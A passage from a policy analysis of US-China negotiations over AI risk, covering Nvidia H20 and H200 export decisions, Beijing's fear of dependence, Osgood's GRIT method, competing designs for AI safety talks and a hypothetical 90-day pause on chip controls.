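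Some requests on AI are similar. A rule that developers must test their models for help with biological weapons is narrow, and Beijing would give up fairly little by agreeing to it. The rule may even be easier to check than a missile contract, because American experts can test any model that a Chinese company releases for download. Checking will get harder if China keeps its best models closed. Beijing would also give up little by agreeing to the incident channel, but compliance would be harder to check, because silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that Beijing has hidden an incident.

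China Focus adds that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, compared with some 50,000 exporters in the trade war. A government can summon the chief executives of so few organisations, whereas in the 1990s Beijing struggled to control even its own arms companies, some of them run by relatives of senior leaders. However, the essay concedes that freely downloadable models will spread beyond either government's control, and the ring magnet case shows that one careless supplier can cause a crisis.

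Limits on AI development look much more like the missile disputes. AI is central to Xi's plans for the economy and the army, so the demand would be broad and require a large sacrifice, which fails Norris's condition that the target can bear the loss from conceding. The terms would also invite another argument like the one over the M-11. If a treaty capped the computing power used in training, a developer could stay just below the cap and improve the model afterwards. The 1994 wording suggests a better approach, because it was based on what a missile could do rather than its advertised range. But testers disagree far more about what an AI model can do than engineers do about a rocket's range.

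American officials should also be careful not to announce more than Beijing has accepted. In 1991 Baker said that China intended to adhere to the missile guidelines, while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it might consider observing them. Medeiros found that officials repeatedly oversold China's commitments in this way, which led Americans to accuse China of breaking promises it had worded to allow exceptions. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting goes well beyond anything Beijing has published, and could lead to a similar dispute over AI in military decisions.

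The largest difference between the chip controls and these earlier cases is that the controls come with no offer to Beijing. In each earlier case, Beijing knew what it would get for agreeing. Washington lifted sanctions in 1994, refrained from imposing them in 1996 and 2015, and in 1997 opened nuclear trade and gave Jiang the summit he wanted.

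## What happened when Washington eased its chip controls?

Washington has twice loosened its chip controls without asking Beijing for anything on AI risk. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip built for the Chinese market, and in January 2026 it allowed limited sales of the much more capable H200. The results are a poor test of either pressure or reassurance, partly because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

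### The H20

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American performance limits. Rhodium Group explains that the chip has too little computing power to be much use for training large models, but its memory makes it very good at running trained ones. On 9 April 2025, in the middle of the tariff fight, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

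On 14 July Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it that it would get licences. Officials said for the first time that the April ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted the ban in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such trade. The administration also argued that Nvidia's return would stop Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself.

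Lutnick made this last argument on CNBC, saying America would keep its best chips but sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that "addicted" has strong cultural undertones in China, presumably because of the nineteenth-century opium trade. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks "insulting". It also reported that the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry then stepped up efforts to steer companies away from the H20, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

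On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator's concern had some basis, because members of Congress were promoting a Chip Security Act that would make chipmakers verify, through built-in tracking or on-site audits, that each chip stayed where Washington had allowed it to go.

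By September, Chinese regulators had banned the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. According to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025), the ban covered the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the latest American controls.

Lutnick probably hastened this result but did not cause it. In 2024, a year before he spoke, the planning commission had introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred H20 installations. After he spoke, officials who wanted companies to buy Chinese chips could quote an American cabinet member to support their case.

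### The H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The formal rule followed on 15 January. Until then, officials had refused licences by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they judge each application on its merits if the seller meets certain conditions. Chinese orders must not delay American customers' orders, and China may receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each batch, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

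Officials again cited American interests. Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and states that its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

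Two days before the rule took effect, White House AI adviser David Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Six months later, on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

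Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that this was about 2 percent of the company's revenue. It was also roughly half of what the H20 had earned in the quarter when Washington restricted it.

The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, a Reuters report, suggests that Chinese companies wanted the chips but Beijing restricted imports. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Bessent's account in November sounded as if the companies were uninterested: he said there had been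 a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips.

Testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also suggests that the companies wanted the chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter the proposed conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them on to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies suggested edits, and Teter then presented their position on a call with American agencies. The committee's Republican majority published this summary to embarrass Nvidia, but the companies would have had little reason to edit the terms if they did not want H200s.

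Keeping the chips out deprived Chinese companies of computing power when they were already short of it. In mid-2025, US government sources estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while other estimates ran to 700,000 or more. The stock in Hong Kong was about three times the lower figure, and the H200 is a strong chip. Huawei was trying to ease the switch to its own chips with software that would let them run models written for Nvidia's.

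Some developers had other ways to get chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let China buy. Others rented chips abroad. When Washington restricted such rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Beijing could refuse H200s with less harm to Chinese companies while they could still use better chips abroad. If the rental rule works, refusing H200s will harm those companies more, and Beijing may start to let the chips in.

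The shipments may have ended largely for reasons other than Chinese policy. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped sending licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure American regulators. China's import limits may have contributed, but they were already in place when Nvidia sold the $2.4 billion of chips.

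Beijing did not ask for the sales to resume. When a reporter asked the following Monday whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips, Guo Jiakun said only that Beijing had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times.

### Did anything on AI risk follow?

China took no action on AI risk after the H20 decision, and nobody in Washington had asked it to. Four months after the H200 rule, Beijing agreed to the dialogue announced in May 2026. By then Washington was asking for talks because it was alarmed by Mythos, and hardly any H200s had reached China. The easing may have helped by calming the trade dispute, but published accounts of the May agreement do not link it to chips.

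The easing of controls offers little support for either side of the American debate. Most of the chips never arrived, so advocates of reassurance cannot credit them for the dialogue. Advocates of pressure cannot say that Beijing took a concession and refused to reciprocate, because Washington never said what it wanted in return. The licensed sales also did too little to improve China's chip supply to test the prediction that a better-supplied China would bargain less.

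Washington was tightening other controls as it relaxed these. When it allowed H20 sales to China again, Rhodium Group was tracking draft American rules to restrict foreign-owned chip plants in China and to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. The subsidiary rule came out that September. Chinese officials who considered all these measures together would not have concluded that American pressure was easing.

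They also could not count on the sales continuing. Washington had banned H20 sales and then allowed them again within about three months, and it had imposed the ban through a letter to Nvidia rather than a published rule. Six days after the H200 rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual chip licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

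### Why did the sales win so little?

At least four explanations could account for why the sales won so little from Beijing. The table shows what we would expect under each if Washington made a different offer.

| Explanation | H200s, openly offered to ease Chinese fears | Nvidia's best chips, on the present terms | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington never offered the sales as reassurance | Beijing becomes readier to discuss AI risk | No effect on AI talks | No effect on AI talks |
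| Beijing saw a dependence trap | It still limits imports | It buys more, but limits these too | It buys eagerly |
| Beijing wants equipment or relief from the Entity List | It shows little interest | It shows some interest | It buys, and offers something in return |
| Beijing pockets concessions | It buys, and offers nothing | It buys, and offers nothing | It buys, and offers nothing |

Washington never offered the sales as reassurance. Officials talked about magnets, jobs, tax revenue and Huawei's market share, and none said the sales should make China feel safer. That explains why Beijing's view of American intentions did not improve, but not why it stopped its own companies from buying. If Beijing had seen the H200 as ordinary business, it would have let the companies buy the chip.

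Fear of dependence explains the refusal better. Rhodium Group describes a basic rule of Chinese security policy, that the country should not let its economy depend on its main rival. Gewirtz's explanation of why regulators blocked purchases is consistent with that rule. Beijing's rationing of the H200 also fits, since ten thousand chips per company would ease a shortage without making a whole industry dependent on Nvidia. If Beijing had objected mainly because the H20 was inferior, it should have welcomed the much better H200, but it held most of those back too.

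Whether Beijing would concede more in exchange for chipmaking equipment is largely unknown, because Washington has not offered any. The idea is plausible because equipment would reduce the dependence that Beijing fears, although the machines would still need foreign parts and servicing. Equipment would also strengthen China for many years, so under the deterrence model it is the most dangerous concession to make. The October 2025 truce suggests that Beijing will give up something for relief from the Entity List, but in that deal it gave up a recent trade restriction of its own, which is far less than a limit on Chinese AI.

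Beijing gave nothing on AI in return, but it also turned away most of the chips on offer, so the charge that it pockets concessions is half right. Supporters of pressure could defend a subtler version, that Beijing could have learned that refusing an American chip brings a better offer. It shut out the H20, and by December Trump was offering the H200. Rhodium Group had warned in 2025 that if Washington loosened its controls whenever Chinese chips improved, Beijing would have one more reason to support its own chipmakers. Trump had other motives, including months of lobbying by Huang, so Beijing may not have planned this, but it could have learned the lesson anyway.

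The missing message and the fear of dependence explain most of what happened. A politer Lutnick might have avoided an insult, but he probably would not have sold many more chips, because Chinese officials would still have noticed that Washington could cut off the supply.

### What would a convincing gesture require?

The H200 sales were not a costly signal, because an American government seeking dominance would also have had good reasons to approve them. Washington took a 25 percent cut of the sales, Nvidia gained customers, and each sale made China slightly more dependent on American technology.

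A sale on those terms could even reduce trust. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to seek security or dominance, and that 40 percent of security-seeking governments would approve the sales, compared with 60 percent of dominance-seeking ones, because the latter favor Chinese dependence. Approval should then lower Beijing's estimate that Washington seeks security from 50 percent to 40 percent. Lutnick's explanation of the policy could only have pushed Beijing in this direction.

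A convincing gesture should also be hard to reverse. Beijing can infer very little about next year from a licence that Washington can cancel next month. But China keeps chips that have already arrived, whatever happens to the licence, unless someone can switch them off from abroad. So when the regulator asked about remote shutdown, it was partly asking whether the sale was final. A large stock of chips inside China would reassure Beijing more than a licence because it would be harder to reverse, but that would also make it a bigger risk for Washington. Gestures that involve no chips avoid this problem.

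Washington could state a limit on the purpose of its controls, for example that they exist to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military and not to hold back China's civilian economy. A speech saying so would be easy to give, and Beijing would probably ignore it, especially since the H200 rule cites technological superiority and Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead. The claim is even harder to believe because officials justified the H20 ban in April by citing supercomputers, then called it a bargaining chip in July. A regulation requiring officials to grant a licence for any export that the stated purpose gave no reason to block would be more convincing, because a government that wanted dominance would be very reluctant to give up that discretion.

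Advance notice of new rules would be easier to arrange. American law lets the Commerce Department issue export controls without warning, and the department did so in January even for a rule that loosened them. The usual objection is that Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile, as they did with advanced memory chips when Washington was slow to close gaps in its rules. This is less of a concern for rented computing power, which nobody can store. Notice, like Xiao's quiet period, would mainly spare Chinese officials embarrassment.

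Kessler's consultation on the H200 went well beyond giving notice, and the reaction shows the political risk. The House Foreign Affairs Committee titled that part of its summary "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions". Having Bessent privately tell He Lifeng about a rule a few days before it appeared would be much easier to defend than sending a draft to Alibaba.

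Washington could also include China in international work on testing AI models. It left China out of the 2024 meeting of safety institutes in San Francisco. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories are far behind American ones in testing for the most serious risks. He thinks they put less effort into voluntary tests because they already have so many government rules to follow. He would have the United States share fairly general information about methods and help China improve its own testing, but not test models jointly. This carries some risk, because knowing how to test for a capability can help a developer build it.

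Better Chinese testing would protect Americans too, so even a US government seeking dominance might agree to help with it, and Beijing would learn little about American intentions from that help. But Beijing would gain a place among those who set the testing methods, which Chinese officials and state media have repeatedly asked for. The testing might also change Beijing's view of the danger. If Chinese experts found an alarming ability in a Chinese model, they would have their own reason to want limits, and their government would be more likely to believe them than to believe Anthropic.

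Binding restraints on American developers would be the most convincing gesture. Washington could require outside experts to test the most capable American models before release, and publish enough of the results for Beijing to see that the rule was being enforced. A government intent on winning a race would resent the delay, unless it wanted the tests for its own safety. The rule would give China no computing power, and it would partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand that American companies face the same audits as Chinese ones.

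Restraint would also be the hardest gesture to get from this administration, since Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September. A long freeze on training could use up all of an eight-month lead, but a four-week test before each release would use up little of it, so testing is the more realistic place to start. Washington could drop the requirement if China did nothing comparable within a year or two.

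## Can pressure and reassurance be combined?

An American testing rule that lapsed unless China adopted something similar would combine reassurance and pressure. Washington would restrain its own companies first, but Beijing would know that the restraint would end if China did not follow.

Coercion requires a promise to end the pressure if China complies, and keeping that promise can itself reassure Beijing. When Washington lifts a penalty on time, its next promise is easier to believe. Beijing also learns a little about American aims, since a government that only wanted to weaken China would have found a reason to keep the penalty.

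Strength can also make reassurance more convincing. A weak government may make concessions to gain time, whatever its later intentions, while a strong one has less need to. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to seek security or dominance, and that half of security-seeking governments would open a data centre to Chinese inspectors. If Washington were weak, 40 percent of dominance-seeking governments in its position might do the same, so opening one would raise Beijing's estimate that Washington seeks security from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If Washington were strong, perhaps 10 percent of dominance-seeking governments would do so, and the estimate would rise to 83 percent.

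These numbers are invented, and the effect is limited because a country two years ahead can easily make gestures that would worry a country eight months ahead. The United States would therefore need a bigger gesture to reassure Beijing if its lead were bigger. If 30 percent of strong dominance-seekers would open the data centre, Beijing's estimate would rise only to about 63 percent.

Pressure can also cancel reassurance, especially if the two come at about the same time. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Commerce acted at the direction of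 the National Security Council and Bessent's own Treasury Department. Bessent gave up nothing by making the speech, so it was already weak evidence of the objective he described, and the rule probably undid whatever good the speech had done.

### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood developed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), a method for a strong country to reassure a rival without disarming. He told a Harvard student group that every Cold War move brought a matching military reaction and a "psychological mirror image", as The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported. He reasoned that conciliatory moves might likewise draw conciliatory replies.

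Under GRIT, a government announces a series of small conciliatory steps and invites its rival to respond in whatever way the rival chooses. It then takes the first step on schedule, without waiting for an agreement, and keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds in kind, the next step is larger. If the rival does nothing, Osgood wanted the government to continue for a considerable time, even through quarrels over other matters. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly to that particular move and keeps the offer open.

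Bunn's main example is President Kennedy, who announced in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The two countries signed the partial test ban that August, and each then cut its military budget and its production of bomb material. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) adds President George H. W. Bush. In September 1991 he announced that he would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later.

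Kennedy and Bush both acted from strength, but they were also lucky. Kennedy spoke eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up little by stopping. Bush was dealing with a Soviet government that was collapsing.

Gorbachev had less success when he went first. He halted all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt to a year and a half, but the United States kept testing and dismissed the halt as propaganda. He won over more sceptics in December 1988 by promising to cut half a million troops, a much bigger concession. This fits the idea that a weaker country has to give up more to be believed, though a handful of cases cannot establish it.

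An American president could use Osgood's GRIT method on AI without a treaty or a Senate vote. Staying patient would be harder, because the United States might have to keep taking steps for months with no visible Chinese response, while critics in Congress accused the president of making concessions for nothing.

### Five designs for the talks

McGuire would combine safety-only talks with maximum pressure, and names no event that would lead Washington to ease the chip controls. This approach would be politically easy in the United States now, because many members of Congress already want tighter controls. The hard part would come later, when Washington would have to accept limits on itself just as its lead was largest.

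Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, propose talks without any bargaining. Technical specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would leave out export controls and Chinese access to the most powerful American models, and the United States would not use the talks to press China to restrict its freely downloadable models. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons, whatever the other does.

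Beijing could easily accept this, but parallel action covers only measures worth taking even if the other country does not, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make nerve gas. If each government would accept a longer testing period before release only on the condition that the other country's companies had to wait too, a forum that excludes such conditions could not produce that agreement.

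Even a modest exchange may arouse suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That is a good argument for persuading American hawks to accept the talks, but it will also confirm the fears of Chinese experts who think joint testing would be a cover for spying.

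A "chips for safety" deal would be an explicit trade. Singer defines it as easing controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures, and says Washington should reject it. He argues this only briefly, but there are good reasons to agree. China would keep the chips even if it later dropped the safety measures. Beijing would also have a reason to delay measures it was going to take anyway, so that it could trade them for concessions from Washington. And Beijing has so far kept out most of the chips it was allowed to buy.

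Mallaby, who favours such a trade, could partly answer this by proposing that Washington release chips in batches, each after Chinese developers had published an agreed set of test results. Beijing rations rare-earth magnets in much the same way. But batches would not ease Beijing's fear of depending on American chips, and would probably make it worse.

In Townhall, Mark Beall proposes a "competitive floor", under which the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint, but the two governments would still coordinate on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control. Each would appoint an official with the authority to set this up, and the coordination would continue however the rest of the relationship went. Beall doesn't rely on pressure to bring limits on development, so his proposal doesn't need a point at which the pressure stops. He has got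 much of what he asked for, since Bessent and He Lifeng now lead a standing dialogue.

However, the floor may not separate the two kinds of activity. If Amodei is right that safety work cannot keep up with development, unrestrained competition above the floor creates some of the danger below it. Beijing has also repeatedly closed useful channels during unrelated disputes.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate the feasibility and value of 12 topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Across both groups, the topics rated highest for feasibility and value combined included AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear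 weapons, controls on what models reveal about biology, and misuse by non-state actors.

Thirteen people from one diplomat's professional network are a small sample, but it is believable that those who have negotiated with Beijing expected less than those who have discussed AI safety with Chinese experts. Kimmel therefore suggests a working group on one or two topics, which would start with information that each side loses little by sharing and work up to closer cooperation. Export controls would stay in the economic talks.

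| Design | What Beijing must believe | What Washington must be able to promise | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only talks with maximum pressure (McGuire) | It cannot catch up, and Washington will later limit itself too | Controls that outlast this president, then real limits on American AI | The lead reaches 18 months and Beijing still refuses limits |
| Modest technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | The meetings are not a cover for spying or for holding back Chinese models | To keep other demands out of the room | After several rounds, neither country has changed how it tests |
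| Chips for safety (Mallaby) | The chips will keep coming and cannot be switched off from abroad | Deliveries that Congress and the next president will not stop | Chips arrive and the promised tests do not, or Washington halts deliveries after China complies |
| Competitive floor (Beall) | Washington will not use shared warnings to gain an advantage | To keep the channel open during a trade or Taiwan crisis | A serious incident happens during a quarrel and nobody calls |
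| Working group that grows (Kimmel) | Small disclosures will not be used against it | To match each Chinese disclosure with one of its own | The third meeting covers the same ground as the first |

Kimmel's plan is the closest to GRIT, although its first steps would be mutual. It and the Brookings plan need very little political support in the United States, a large advantage at the moment. Neither explains how the governments would get from sharing information to accepting limits that require them to give something up.

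### What can Washington promise?

Bessent leads the AI dialogue, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. On 13 November he complained on CNBC that Commerce had gone months without adding Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to an export control list. He said the departments of State and Defense and the US Trade Representative agreed with the Treasury, but Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called his complaint an unusually public rebuke. Bessent also said that Trump wanted China to have no Nvidia chips better than the H100, although the administration had been willing to license the better H200 since January.

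The economist Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, says that Beijing sees the infighting in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to. But the split might make a promise of restraint easier to keep. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly resisted tighter limits, so his department would have little reason to break a pause on new rules. The threat to a pause would come from Congress and from the Treasury, whose secretary would be offering it.

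Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. By 4 December, Republican leaders had already cleared three chip bills for the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act includes the tracking requirement, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In July, Beijing had denounced the plan to add the bills to the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

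*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that writing export controls into law would stop future presidents from trading them away. That is largely true of a flat ban, but less true of a law that lets Congress block individual licences. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House's first draft of AI Overwatch would give Congress 30 days to stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to overrule him.

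Congress could also write into a law the conditions for lifting its restrictions. Its 1985 hold on nuclear trade with China, for example, was to end once a president certified that Beijing was not helping other countries to build nuclear weapons, as Clinton did in January 1998. If a chip law had a similar clause, Beijing would know what it had to do and what it would get. None of the three bills is known to contain such a clause for AI safety.

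Trump's own offers are vaguer. He told Fox News in November that "in two years or three years, I would, if I were here," allow Blackwell sales, because better chips would exist by then. He asked for nothing in return. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so he would have about two months left in office after two years and would be out of office after three. He also expects Blackwells to be obsolete within a year. Even a government seeking dominance would sell obsolete chips, so Beijing can learn little from the remark.

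The trade truce is more concrete, but the two governments have extended it only to 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress convenes. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that China suspended an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods for two months from 10 November. In the same article, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that the elections will change Beijing's view of the United States very much. She expects more uncertainty but thinks Trump's preferences will still count.

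Washington can therefore make believable promises if they are short-term and the president can keep them on his own. CNA reports that Trump showed some restraint of this kind when he put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. But that delay was a courtesy tied to his travel dates, and Beijing didn't have to do anything to earn or prolong it.

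### What can Beijing promise?

Xi faces no hostile legislature and could still be in power in ten years, so he can make longer-term commitments than Trump can. He can also order Chinese AI companies to cooperate. But nobody in China can force him to keep his word, and Beijing's record on missiles and trade suggests that it is most likely to keep promises that serve its interests.

Trade is the closest current test of whether pressure and reassurance can be combined. American officials said before the summit that China had not fully honoured its pledges to buy farm goods. Beijing ties larger purchases to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two governments had not finished that deal by mid-November. Each government can say it is waiting for the other, and the same could easily happen with AI.

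Ambiguous wording is another risk. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China from foreign technology. An American negotiator could sign an agreement on "AI security incidents" and later find that Beijing had mainly promised to report foreign spying.

Beijing may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, in which officials hid cases, China built a national system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly, but local officials in Wuhan still held back information in the first weeks of COVID-19. The manager of a Chinese or American AI laboratory whose program had broken into a foreign bank would have similar reasons to keep quiet. If each government required its companies to report incidents, as Triolo wants, it would therefore also have to give some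 protection to those that did.

Some Chinese promises are much easier to check than others. Americans can see who attends a meeting and read a threshold that both governments have published. Early steps should rely on promises of this kind.

### A hypothetical 90-day pause

In one possible exchange, which neither government has proposed, Washington would begin a 90-day pause on new chip controls against China on 11 January 2027, the day after the truce is due to expire. Existing rules would stay in force, and prosecutors would still pursue smugglers. In return, Washington would ask Beijing to send a delegation made up mostly of engineers and model testers, and to agree in writing by 11 April on which incidents the two governments must report.

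The threshold might cover any case in which an AI system, without permission, enters computers in the other country or disrupts a hospital, bank or power grid there. Each government would have 72 hours after learning of such a case to warn the other. Vaguer terms would be easier to negotiate but harder to apply. Under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, for example, governments are to report releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, but the convention doesn't specify how much radiation that is.

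The pause combines both policies if Washington promises the first 90 days unconditionally and makes any renewal depend on what Beijing does. The unconditional period follows Osgood, and the conditional renewal is ordinary coercion combined with a promise. Outsiders could check most of Washington's compliance because the government publishes its export rules. But the pause would also have to cover private letters to companies, since Washington used one to stop H20 sales in 2025. Washington would also need to state at the start that the pause excludes any new rules Commerce might have to write if Congress passed the chip bills.

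Such a pause could win only small concessions from Beijing. Suppose Beijing expects an even chance of a new rule in those 90 days, and the rule would do China 4 units of harm a year. A delay of about three months avoids 1 unit, so the pause is worth 0.5 on average. If Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Congress will impose something similar anyway, the pause lowers the risk only from 50 to 30 percent and is worth 0.2. In return, Beijing might agree to an awkward meeting and a page of definitions, which are also useful to it, but it would not accept foreign inspectors.

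The two theories predict different results. If McGuire is right, Beijing will probably accept the relief, send diplomats who ask for more, and drag out the negotiations to win another 90 days. Chinese companies might also use the time to rent whatever computing power they expect the next rule to restrict. If Triolo is right, Chinese officials will probably find it easier to send engineers and let them discuss technical risks. Xiao Qian would expect something similar, since she asked only for a quiet period before talks. The percentages below are guesses at how likely each result would be under each theory.

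| Result | If pressure works better | If pressure gets in the way | Which theory gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers come, and the governments agree a threshold in time | 20% | 45% | The critics of pressure, by 2.25 to 1 |
| Engineers come, but there is no threshold | 25% | 25% | Neither |
| Diplomats come and ask for chips | 35% | 25% | Supporters of pressure, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Beijing stalls, then agrees a threshold soon after a new chip rule | 20% | 5% | Supporters of pressure, by 4 to 1 |

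Someone who began undecided should think there is about a 69 percent chance that the critics are right after the best result, and an 80 percent chance that supporters of pressure are right after the last result. A meeting full of diplomats should change few minds, because both theories are consistent with it.

Each camp could explain away a result that went against it. If Beijing agreed to an incident threshold during the pause, supporters of pressure could say that the threshold requires so little of Beijing that it would have agreed anyway. They might be right, but their explanation would look weaker if Beijing settled the threshold within weeks of the pause starting, after months of delay. If the pause failed, the critics could say that 90 days cannot repair years of distrust. They might be right too, but they would then have to say how long a pause should last before its failure counted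 against them.

If the United States imposed a new control halfway through the pause, Beijing could reasonably withdraw its delegation, and nobody could tell whether it had ever meant to agree. Chinese officials would also learn that a promise from Bessent does not bind Commerce or Congress, so they would value the next pause less.
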